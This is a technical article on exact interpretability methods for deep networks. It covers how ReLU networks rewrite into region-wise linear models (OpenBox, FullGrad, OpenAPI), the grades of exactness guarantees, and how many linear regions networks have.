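# Exact interpretability methods for deep networks and the limits of the piecewise linear assumption

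## What does it mean for an explanation of a neural network to be exact?

Exact interpretability methods explain the output of a trained neural network and come with a mathematical proof that the explanation is correct. The proof may show that a simple formula gives the same output as the network, or that a stated fact about the network holds for every input in a specified set. A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan application, transforms them in many steps, and returns other numbers, such as a score for each possible answer. Anyone who has the network can repeat this calculation, but it is hard to find a correct explanation of the output that is shorter than the calculation.

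Most of the known proofs are for networks made of piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight pieces. Modern language models use smoothly curved functions and products of quantities that all depend on the input, and only some of the proofs apply to them.

Most explanation methods in everyday use come with no proof. A prominent example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To explain how a network classified a photograph, LIME cuts the photograph into patches and makes thousands of copies with random patches greyed out. It runs the network on every copy and fits a linear function of a few patches to the resulting scores by least squares, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. This function is called the surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation.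 LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier.

The procedure does not guarantee that the surrogate agrees with the network anywhere, even at the original photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where the model is strongly nonlinear near the input, and they suggested estimating the quality of the fit from the samples and showing it to the user. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many later variants and lists fidelity and stability among the problems they try to fix. Stability is a problem because repeated runs on the same input can yield different explanations.

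The gap between the surrogate and the network can be large. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, ran LIME on 160 explanation tasks, using small networks trained on 16 tabular datasets and allowing five coefficients per explanation. In all 160, the surrogate's output differed from the network's at the explained input. The average difference ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 across datasets, for outputs between −1 and 1. They used LIME's default settings and were testing a rival method of their own, so other settings might well narrow the gap, but LIME's objective has no term that would close it. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) provides a cruder check by turning explanations into decision rules on three lending datasets. LIME's rules had false positive rates between 3.33% and 19.78%, while the other explainers' rules had no false positives.

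### The parts of a network

A *layer* takes a list of numbers x and computes Wx + b, where the matrix W holds the *weights* and the list b holds the *biases*. Two such layers in a row are equivalent to one, since W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). Networks therefore apply a nonlinear *activation function* to each number between layers.

The simplest common activation function is *ReLU*, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Max-pooling*, common in image networks, returns the largest of a small group of numbers. Both are piecewise linear, and so is any network that combines only these with linear layers. The input space of such a *piecewise linear network* splits into finitely many flat-sided pieces, and on each piece the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

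Smooth activation functions have no linear pieces. The *sigmoid*, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises gradually from 0 to 1. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) describes an automated search that found *Swish*, x · sigmoid(βx), which is also called SiLU when β = 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed *GELU*, x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey, gives x · sigmoid(1.702x) as an approximation to GELU, which is Swish with β = 1.702. The graphs of Swish and GELU resemble ReLU with a rounded corner and a shallow dip below zero, but neither is exactly straight over any interval.

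The *gradient* of an output lists how fast that output changes as each input changes. The gradients of several outputs form a matrix, the *Jacobian*. Within one piece of a piecewise linear network, the Jacobian is constant. In a smooth network it generally varies from point to point, so a linear function built from it at one point is only approximate elsewhere. Even in a ReLU network, the Jacobian may stay constant only over very short distances. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021) fed an image classifier successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself.

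The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax is not piecewise linear, but it preserves order, so an exact formula for the logits also determines which class the network predicts.

Language models are mostly *transformers*, the architecture of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer cuts text into tokens, represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an *attention* step, which mixes information between tokens. Linear maps turn the token vectors into queries Q, keys K and values V, and the step computes

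softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a key vector. The softmax yields, for each token, a set of weights that add up to one, and the output for that token is the weighted average of the value vectors. The *feed-forward* part of the block is a small network that processes each token vector separately, usually with GELU or Swish inside; many recent models also multiply two such intermediate results together. *Normalisation* rescales each vector by dividing it by a measure of its own size, such as its standard deviation or root mean square.

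### Four grades of guarantee

Researchers use the word "exact" for several different claims. Four of them recur, and each needs its own name.

An explanation has *pointwise equality* when it reproduces the network's output at one input but is not guaranteed to do so at any other. For example, x · sigmoid(x) equals 0.881x at x = 2, but at x = 1 the function gives 0.731 and 0.881x gives 0.881. The detached Jacobian of a language model, which analysts compute by differentiating with gates, attention weights and normalisation factors held at their current values, guarantees only pointwise equality.

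*Regional equality* means that the explanation equals the network at every input in a region. For example, max(0, x) equals x for all x ≥ 0. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses this sense of exactness, which it defines as mathematical equivalence to the network. Its method, OpenBox, rewrites a piecewise linear network as a set of linear classifiers, one per region.

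A *verified property* is a statement proved true for every input in a given set. For example, x · sigmoid(x) is less than 2 for every x between −1 and 2, because the sigmoid never reaches 1. For real networks, the property is more often that the predicted class stays the same under small changes to the input. A *neural network verifier* is a program that tries to prove that no input in the set breaks the property. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) uses verifiers to certify sufficient explanations, which are sets of input features that, when held fixed, keep the prediction the same however the other features vary within given limits. According to the paper, a verifier can give exact answers when the network and the property are both piecewise linear, but in practice it often saves time by using a *relaxation*, which encloses the network between simpler bounds. A property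 proved for the relaxation also holds for the network, but a failed proof may only mean that the bounds were too loose.

An *error bound* is a proved limit on how far the explanation can differ from the network over a stated set of inputs. For example, x · sigmoid(x) stays within 0.28 of max(0, x) for every x. A bound can be much tighter over part of the input range. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) proves that, for positive x, GELU differs from x by at most e^(−x²/2)/√(2π). Replacing GELU with the identity for inputs above 3 therefore introduces an error smaller than 0.0045.

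Some of these grades imply others. Regional equality implies pointwise equality at every input in the region, and is equivalent to an error bound of zero there. An error bound can also establish a verified property. For example, if an approximation is within 0.1 of every network logit over a whole set of inputs, and its leading logit stays more than 0.2 ahead of the rest, the network's predicted class cannot change on that set.

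Pointwise equality is the weakest grade of exactness because so many explanations satisfy it. Suppose a network has three inputs, all equal to 1, and returns 6. The weights (6, 0, 0), (2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 6) all reproduce the output, but they attribute it to different inputs. Regional equality removes this ambiguity if the region has some width in every direction, because only one linear formula then fits. However, that formula may be wrong outside the region. The formula "x" matches max(0, x) exactly when x is positive but is wrong by 5 at x = −5. If the regions are tiny, a barely visible change to an image may move it out of the region where the formula holds.

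A verified property may leave the network's scores unknown. For example, a proof that no small change in brightness stops a network from recognising a stop sign gives no formula for the "stop sign" score, which may vary widely while remaining the highest. An explanation with a good error bound may also be wrong at almost every input. On the interval from −1 to 1, the line x/2 + 1/4 is always within 0.25 of max(0, x) but equals it at only two points. A claim of exactness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the grade of exactness and the set of inputs.

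### Proofs from the weights and confidence from samples

All four grades, as defined here, rest on deduction from the network's weights and allow no exceptions. Other work offers *statistical guarantees*, which come from running the network on random samples and hold with high probability.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe a case where LIME selected enough patches of a photograph for an image classifier to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but adding three more patches from the photograph changed the prediction to "coral reef". They call an explanation *hard stable* if no addition of up to r features changes the prediction. Checking every possible addition is usually infeasible, so they sample additions at random and measure the share that leave the prediction unchanged. By their theorem, 738 samples are enough to put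 the measured share within 0.05 of the true share with 95% probability.

They also offer a sampling test for hard stability. If 59 random additions all preserve the prediction, one can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of additions would change it. This falls well short of hard stability. With 100 features left to add and r = 3, there are 166,751 possible choices, and more than 8,000 of them could still flip the answer. An adversary who can choose the input may need only a small share of exceptions. However, sampling needs no access to the weights and works on networks far too large for a verifier. An earlier technique, which they set out to improve on, proves hard stability only for a smoothed version of the classifier that averages predictions over many randomly masked inputs, so the proof doesn't apply to the original classifier.

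An explanation can have both a certain guarantee and a probabilistic one. Koriche and colleagues force their linear explanations to match the network at the explained input, so equality there is certain. For neighbouring inputs, they bound the average error with high probability over the samples. For five coefficients chosen from 100 features, with a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their theorem requires about 2.9 million samples, although a few thousand were enough in their experiments. The following sections cover guarantees proved from the weights and include statistical guarantees only for comparison.

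### Exactness and understanding

None of these grades of guarantee ensures that a person will understand the explanation. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between *plausibility*, how reasonable an explanation appears to a reader, and *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. The guarantees above apply only to faithfulness, and only to the part of it that the proved statement covers.

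Length is the most obvious obstacle. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that even a linear model is unreadable when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to its output. The classifier in the barbell example takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so an exact linear formula for one of its logits has 150,528 weights. Sufficient explanations are shorter but can still be too long. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once, and they turned to probabilistic explanations because the provable ones often involve too many features.

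## Why can a ReLU network be rewritten exactly as a set of linear models?

For a given input, each hidden unit of a ReLU network is either on, and passes its input through unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. The set of units that are on is the input's *activation pattern*. Under a fixed pattern every step is linear, so the network reduces to a linear function of the input plus a constant. All inputs with the same pattern share that function, so the network is equivalent to a set of linear models, one for each pattern that occurs.

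### From pattern to formula

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

At the input (1, 0.5), both hidden units receive 0.5, so both are on and ReLU changes nothing. Deleting it gives y = 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5, which simplifies to x₁ − 3x₂ + 1.5. The network and the formula both return 1. At (0.6, 0.2), h₁ receives 0.4 and stays on, but h₂ receives −0.2 and outputs zero. The formula there is 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, and the output is 1.3. With the two remaining patterns, the whole network becomes a list of four linear models:

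| Units on | Inputs with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₁ − 3x₂ + 1.5 |
| h₁ only | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5 |
| h₂ only | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | −x₁ − x₂ + 1.5 |
| neither | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0.5 |

The same substitution works for a network of any size. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. For one hidden layer,

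y = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂).

Each additional layer adds one weight matrix and one D to the product, and the result always has the form Wx + b. Chu and colleagues derive this form for any piecewise linear activation function. If a unit is on the piece rz + t, the slope r goes into D and the intercept t goes into the constant. Each row of W is the gradient of one output, so standard software can compute it by backpropagation.

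*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) traces the name *unwrapping* for this rewriting to Sudjianto and colleagues (2020). It also splits the local model by the paths through particular hidden units. At (1, 0.5), for example, the weight of 1 on x₁ is the sum of 2 along the path through h₁ and −1 along the path through h₂. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, built a method called Re3 on the same piecewise linear structure. It reproduced individual predictions without error on tabular and image data, as expected from the algebra.

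### Why the regions are polytopes

Each unit in the first hidden layer receives a linear function of the input, so the statement "this unit is on" is a linear inequality. Fixing the pattern of the first layer makes its outputs linear in the input. The units of the second layer then also receive linear functions of the input, and their states add more linear inequalities. By the last hidden layer, the full pattern amounts to one inequality per ReLU unit. (Chu and colleagues count two, because a piece of a general activation function can have two ends.)

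A linear inequality keeps the inputs on one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that satisfy a finite number of these inequalities form a convex polytope, a flat-sided set that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The polytope can be unbounded, as all four regions in the table are. Two activation patterns can produce the same formula, so the set of inputs that share a formula need not be convex. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) allows for this by defining a piece as a finite number of convex parts joined along their faces.

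In deeper layers the boundaries can bend. Suppose the example had a second-layer unit ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). Where both first-layer units are on, the input to this ReLU is 2x₁ − 2, so the unit switches on at x₁ = 1. Where only h₁ is on, the input is x₁ − x₂ − 1, so the unit switches on at x₁ = x₂ + 1. The boundary bends where these two lines meet, at (1, 0) on the border between the two regions. It is still straight inside each region of the earlier layer, which is sufficient for the proof.

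### Max-pooling and maxout

Max-pooling also picks one of several linear functions, and Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, put it in a common form with ReLU. Their building block is the *max-affine spline*, the largest of a finite number of linear functions with constants:

s(x) = max over r of (aᵣ · x + cᵣ).

ReLU, max-pooling and the absolute value, max(−u, u), each return the largest of several linear functions. A *maxout* unit does the same with linear functions whose weights the network learns. In each case, the activation pattern records which function is largest. If a pooling step covers four pixels and the second is the brightest, the output is x₂, the matching row of slopes is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the region satisfies x₂ ≥ x₁, x₂ ≥ x₃ and x₂ ≥ x₄. The slopes and constants of the linear functions also determine the boundaries between regions.

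Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that any composition of such steps with fully connected or convolutional layers is piecewise linear. In a convolutional network, W is a product of convolution matrices and 0–1 matrices for ReLU and for pooling. In a residual network, where a skip connection carries a layer's input around its activation function, each factor becomes a sum of two matrices. The exact rewriting therefore covers the classic ReLU image classifiers. For smooth activation functions, their theory guarantees only an arbitrarily close approximation, although their sequel, *From Hard to Soft* (2018), derives Swish as a softened version of the ReLU choice.

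A max-affine spline is convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards, but a network built from several is usually not convex, because negative weights flip some of the bends downwards, as −h₂ does in the example. If all weights after the first layer are non-negative and the activation functions never decrease, every output is convex and the whole network is one large maximum of linear functions.

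### OpenBox

OpenBox, the method of Chu and colleagues, turns the derivation into an algorithm. It runs the network on each training input and records the activation pattern. For each new pattern, it multiplies out the layers and stores the resulting linear classifier with the inequalities that define its region. For layer sizes n₁, n₂, …, n_L, this takes (n₂n₃ + n₃n₄ + … + n_{L−1}n_L)(n₁ + 1) multiplications per new pattern. In the worst case, every training input has its own pattern, and the total computation grows linearly with the number of training inputs.

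The stored model gives two kinds of explanation. The *decision features* of a class are its row of W, which gives the effect of each input feature on that class's logit. The *polytope boundary features* are the weights in the inequalities that bound the input's region, and they explain why the input belongs to that region. Many of these inequalities are redundant because the others imply them, so OpenBox removes the redundant ones first.

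Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on very small networks. One had two inputs and hidden layers of 4, 16 and 2 units, and was trained on 20,000 synthetic points. Its 22 hidden units allow 2²², or about 4.2 million, conceivable patterns, of which OpenBox found 266. The other networks learned to tell ankle boots from bags or coats from pullovers in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 greyscale pictures of clothing, with 8,000 training images for each task. These networks had layers of 784, 8, 2 and 2 units, so a new pattern took only 15,700 multiplications. Of 1,024 conceivable patterns, OpenBox found 78 for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers. The reported sizes may contain an error, since the paper's list of boundaries for boots and bags includes an eleventh unit in a layer of eight.

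The comparison with LIME used a sample of 600 test images per task, because LIME could not process the full test set within 24 hours. OpenBox matched the network's predicted probability on every image. LIME's surrogate was somewhat inaccurate for boots and bags and very inaccurate for coats and pullovers, and some of its "probabilities" were below 0 or above 1. This result follows largely from how the methods are designed, because OpenBox uses the network's weights to rearrange its arithmetic, while LIME uses only its outputs.

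They also used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction, to compare each image's explanation with that of its nearest neighbour in the data. OpenBox scored 1 on about half of the images, and LIME scored lower throughout. In another test, setting the pixels OpenBox weighted most heavily to zero changed the predicted probability more, and flipped more labels, than zeroing the same number chosen by LIME. However, zeroing pixels can push an image into another region, so the local formula does not guarantee the size of the change.

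### What OpenBox's exactness covers

The equality holds for the logits, but softmax makes the probabilities nonlinear even inside a region. With two classes, raising the difference between the logits from 1 to 2 to 3 raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.881 to 0.953, so the gradient of a probability varies within a region. Softmax also makes the decision features of a single class easy to misread. Suppose the two classes are "coat" and "pullover", and a pixel has weight 2 for "coat" and weight 3 for "pullover". Brightening the pixel raises the coat logit but lowers the probability of "coat". Only the difference between two rows of W shows which of the two classes a feature favours.

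Chu and colleagues describe the full set of linear classifiers as equivalent to the network, but their algorithm stores only the classifiers for regions that contain training data. These classifiers are exact within their regions. Chu and colleagues suggest adding a classifier whenever a new input needs one, which works well for explaining individual predictions but can't support a claim about all inputs. Because the algorithm counts only regions that contain training data, 266 is a lower bound on the number of patterns in the synthetic task. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022), a method for analysing neural networks that control robots, enumerates the pieces by moving from one region to the next, so it does not depend on a dataset.

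Chu and colleagues also ask for consistency, meaning that similar inputs should receive similar explanations, but they prove only that inputs in the same region receive identical ones. In the worked network, (0.8, 0.79) and (0.8, 0.81) are almost the same point but lie on opposite sides of a boundary. Their outputs are close, at −0.07 and −0.11, but their formulas are x₁ − 3x₂ + 1.5 and −x₁ − x₂ + 1.5, so the weight on x₁ changes from 1 to −1. Both formulas are correct. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, but its slopes can change abruptly at a boundary.

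The explanations were not always readable either. Chu and colleagues call the decision features of the ordinary coat-and-pullover network cluttered. They retrained it with constraints that keep the weights non-negative and push many to zero. The features then highlighted the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover, while test accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%. They judged readability by looking at the pictures and ran no study with users.

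The constrained networks were also almost linear. For boots and bags, a single region held all but 12 of the 8,000 training images. For coats and pullovers, one region held 7,874, and its linear classifier labelled 89.4% of them correctly. Chu and colleagues' own figures give little support to their "divide and conquer" interpretation, in which the network sets aside a few difficult images so that a linear classifier can separate the rest better. Even if the classifier from the large coat-and-pullover region mislabelled every image outside that region, it would be right on about 88% of the training set. The ordinary logistic regression they used as a baseline is also a linear classifier, but it scored 84.7%. A better-fitted linear model might have closed much of the gap without any division into regions.

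When the data spread over many regions, one option is to merge them. *REALM* (2026) groups regions into a few larger ones on which the network is approximately linear. This makes the explanation short enough to use, but it no longer matches the network exactly.

### What happens to the constant term

Explanations based on Wx + b usually display W and leave out b. In the worked network at (1, 0.5), the weighted inputs x₁ − 3x₂ sum to −0.5, and adding the constant 1.5 gives an output of 1. With both hidden units off, the weights are zero and the constant is the entire output. Unlike the fixed b of an ordinary linear model, b in a ReLU network changes from region to region, so it carries information about the input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, cites an experiment in which a classifier that used only b labelled more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images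 correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing among the 100 classes.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, worked out where the constant comes from. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, and it follows that the output equals the gradient times the input. A bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Applying the same rule to these extra inputs gives

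f(x) = (gradient with respect to x) · x + (gradient with respect to the biases) · (the biases).

At (1, 0.5), the output's gradient with respect to the bias of −1 in h₂ is −1, so that bias contributes (−1)(−1) = 1. The output bias contributes the other 0.5 of the constant 1.5. Each bias belongs to a particular unit, so the decomposition also shows which units the constant comes from. The terms add up to the output itself, whereas many attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, divide up the difference between the output and the output at a baseline input, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

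Srinivas and Fleuret also argue that no map with one score per input feature can both depend only on the region's linear model and let us recover the output from the map and the input. A linear model of D features has D + 1 parameters, but a map has only D scores, so two different models must share a map. This argument requires the scores to vary continuously with the parameters, since otherwise one could encode the bias b in the distant decimal places of a weight. Any useful map meets that condition. The problem doesn't arise in networks without biases.

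Their full decomposition has both properties, but it contains a score for every bias as well as every pixel, so it can't be viewed as one picture. For convolutional networks, they compress it into a heat map called FullGrad. They take absolute values, rescale each layer's map to lie between 0 and 1, enlarge it to the size of the image and add up the results. FullGrad omits the biases of fully connected layers because they have no position in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret state that the heat map is approximate. It did well in their main tests, where blacking out the pixels it ranked lowest changed the output of an ImageNet classifier less than it did for four rival methods. But the best way to build the map depended on the task. When they removed pixels to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, a version that kept the signs worked much better, though it did worse on the main tests.

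### Recovering the local model from queries

OpenBox and FullGrad both need the network's weights, which companies that sell access to a model seldom publish. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, showed that queries can be enough. Their method, OpenAPI, relies on the fact that softmax becomes linear again after taking the logarithm of a ratio. If p and q are the predicted probabilities of two classes, then within one region

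ln(p/q) = d · x + e,

where d is the difference between the two classes' rows of W and e is the difference between their constants. With n input features, this equation has n + 1 unknowns. The explained input and n random points near it provide n + 1 equations, which have a unique solution with probability 1. If some of the points lie in another region, however, the solution is wrong and nothing reveals the mistake.

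OpenAPI adds one more point as a check. If all n + 2 equations have a common solution, that solution is the true local model with probability 1, because a wrong solution could satisfy the extra equation only if a random point landed exactly on a particular flat surface. If there is no common solution, OpenAPI halves the size of the sampling box and tries again. The search eventually succeeds for any input in the interior of a region, because some box around that input fits inside the region.

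Cong and colleagues tried this on a ReLU network with layers of 784, 256, 128, 100 and 10 units, trained on Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST's handwritten digits, and used OpenBox to supply the correct answers. OpenBox would need about 36.6 million multiplications per pattern, roughly 150 times as many as running the network once. OpenAPI needed an average of 10.3 rounds for Fashion-MNIST and 10.8 for MNIST. At 785 new points per round, that is more than 8,000 queries to explain one image. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and nine halvings shrink the box from 1 to about 0.002, which gives an idea of how close the boundaries are.

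OpenAPI came closer to the correct weights than every other method that used only queries. LIME struggled even though Cong and colleagues adapted it to fit the logarithms of the ratios, which made an exact fit possible in principle. With ridge regression, which penalises large weights, its surrogate became a constant when the samples were very close together. Plain linear regression did much better, but it still needed a good sampling distance, and no single distance suits all inputs and models.

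The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. When the network assigns one class a probability very close to 1, nearby points produce almost identical outputs, and rounding errors exceed the differences that OpenAPI relies on. A service that rounds its probabilities would presumably cause the same problem sooner. The guarantee also assumes that the hidden model is piecewise linear, which a user who can only send queries cannot confirm. The equations would never agree exactly on a smooth model, but any real program must accept small discrepancies, and once the box is small enough, the effect of the curvature falls below that tolerance. The program would then report a local approximation as an exact model. Even when the model is piecewise linear, OpenAPI returns the local formula without the inequalities that bound its region, so the user does not know where the formula stops applying.

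## How many linear regions does a network have, and do they mean anything?

OpenBox stores a local model only for the regions that contain its data. A complete list would include a local model for every activation pattern that occurs in the input space, which is far too many to write down for most networks of practical size.

### Regions made by one layer

With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a line. In *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013) count the regions by adding the lines one at a time. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, a new line crosses each of the m existing lines once. The crossing points divide the new line into m + 1 pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. The count therefore runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on. Two units can produce all four on/off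 patterns, as in the worked network of the previous section, but three units produce at most seven of the eight.

With d inputs the lines become hyperplanes, and n units make at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. Randomly chosen weights reach this maximum with probability 1. For 20 units it depends on the number of inputs as follows:

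| Inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 5 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 616,666 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 |

With 20 or more inputs, all 2²⁰ patterns occur. Image classifiers often have at least as many inputs as units in the first hidden layer. The larger network that Cong and colleagues probed with OpenAPI had 784 inputs and 256 first-layer units. If the 256 rows of weights are linearly independent, as they almost always are, that layer alone makes 2²⁵⁶ regions, or about 10⁷⁷. Many of these may lie outside the range of real pixel values, but the rest are still too many to list.

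### How depth multiplies regions

A deep network can create regions by folding its input. For example, two units can together compute t(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2). As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so 0.2 and 0.8 both give 0.4, and the next layer produces the same output for both. If that layer applies t again, the result has four linear pieces between 0 and 1. Ten such layers produce 1,024 pieces from 20 units, whereas a single layer of 20 units produces at most 21.

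Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, extended this construction to d inputs. They proved that with L layers of n units each, where n is at least d, some choice of weights gives at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d)]

regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. The number grows exponentially with the number of layers. For two inputs and three layers of 20 units it is 100 × 100 × 211, or 2.11 million, while a single layer of 60 units makes at most 1,831. These millions of local models are far from independent, since the network derives them all from the same weights and folding repeats the same computation in many places. Pascanu and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a network that could set every piece separately would badly overfit its data.

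Depth does not always raise the maximum number of linear regions. In *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) proved that when there are at least as many inputs as hidden units, putting all the units in one layer allows more regions than dividing them equally among several. They also found that a narrow early layer limits how many regions later layers can add. With 784 inputs, their upper bound is 4,192,510 regions for a layer of 18 units followed by one of 4, but 9,109 when the order is reversed. A layer of four units outputs four numbers, so the later boundaries can cut the input space in only four independent directions.

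### Counting regions exactly

Serra and colleagues also counted the regions of trained networks, using a mixed-integer solver, which searches for solutions in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a hidden unit that receives the number a, they write a = h − g, with h and g both non-negative, and add a variable z that must be 0 or 1, with h ≤ Mz and g ≤ M(1 − z) for some large constant M. If z = 1, then g must be zero, so h = a and the unit is on. If z = 0, then h must be zero and the unit is off. A choice of z for every unit is feasible only if some input produces that pattern, so counting feasible choices counts regions. An input exactly on a boundary allows both values of z, which could cause double counting. To avoid this, the solver maximises the smallest output among the active units and counts a pattern only if that maximum is positive.

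Serra and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on MNIST, with 22 units divided between two hidden layers in various ways and ten networks for each division. The solver found every region within the pixel range. The counts varied with layer width much as expected from the bottleneck in the bound. Among networks with no very narrow layer, they saw initial evidence of a relation between the number of regions and accuracy, though all of these networks were tiny.

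A more recent method, *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026), searches outwards from one region. It starts with a bounded polytope of inputs, such as a box around an image, and uses linear programs to find which first-layer boundaries cross it. From one region, the algorithm crosses each face into the neighbouring region, and continues until it meets no new neighbours. It then divides each region by the boundaries of the next layer in the same way. The search finds every region with positive volume, because a straight line can always be drawn between two regions that crosses the boundaries one at a time, so a chain of neighbours connects them. But dividing a single region by a layer of n units can take on the order of n^(d+1) linear programs, where d is the number of inputs, which limits the method to networks with few inputs or to boxes that few boundaries cross. *Computing Linear Regions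 in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) instead uses a tree search to avoid trying every conceivable activation pattern.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting regions exactly is computationally hard in general (#P-hard), even for networks with one hidden layer and arbitrary weights. Bounds on the number of regions are easier to extend to new architectures. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) gives them for piecewise linear Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a separate function for each connection.

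### Trained networks stay far below the maximum

The constructions that reach millions of regions need carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, asked how many regions to expect when the weights are random. For N units and d inputs, with N at least d, they proved that the average number of regions per unit volume, in any sufficiently large cube, is at most

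(TN)^d / d!,

where T depends on the size of the network's gradients and on how its biases are distributed. Depth does not appear in the formula, although a deep, narrow network can have a larger T. The explanation they give is that a network has many patterns only if individual units switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves. That requires either very steep slopes or finely coordinated ones, and neither is likely at a sensible random initialisation. Both also seem hard to learn by gradient descent.

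The evidence for trained networks is experimental, since nothing guarantees that T stays bounded as the weights change. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST for 20 epochs and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two random training images. The count started near N²/2, fell slightly, recovered and never grew exponentially. For three layers of 20 units, N²/2 is 1,800, while the maximum on a plane is at least 2.11 million. Training on random data, which should favor more regions, made little difference. Their earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), found a similar pattern along lines, where the average count grows in proportion to the number of units. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) also counts pieces exactly along one-dimensional paths, then divides the count by the theoretical maximum to measure how much of that maximum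 a network uses.

"Few" here is relative to an enormous maximum. When inputs outnumber the N hidden units, Hanin and Rolnick's bound becomes 2ᴺ, the number of conceivable activation patterns. They found their low counts on two-dimensional planes through the input space, and those counts do not make it feasible to list every region for an image classifier with hundreds of inputs.

### How far one local model reaches

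Explaining a single prediction requires only one region, and the size of that region matters more than the total number of regions. The distance from an input to a hidden unit's boundary is the absolute value of what the unit receives, divided by the length of that quantity's gradient. The smallest of these distances across all units is the radius within which the local formula is exact in every direction. In the worked network at (1, 0.5), both units receive 0.5 and both gradients have length √2, so x₁ − 3x₂ + 1.5 is exact within a distance of 0.35. At (0.8, 0.79) the same local formula applies, but h₁ receives only 0.01, so the radius is 0.007.

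Just past the boundary, at (0.8, 0.81) for example, the formula's output is still nearly right, but its weight on x₁ already has the wrong sign. Further away, each new boundary crossed can add to the error, and we can't calculate from the formula alone how large the total error could get.

Larger networks tend to have smaller regions. If the number of regions on a plane grows as N²/2, where N is the number of units, doubling N makes the average region in a given square about half as wide. For real images, OpenAPI needed sampling boxes about 0.002 wide, which is less than the step between neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image file (1/255, or about 0.004, on the same scale). An exact explanation of an image may therefore fail for a copy in which every pixel differs by one grey level.

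Averages also hide very small regions. Wei and colleagues warn that sampling can systematically miss them, especially near decision boundaries, where they matter most to the prediction.

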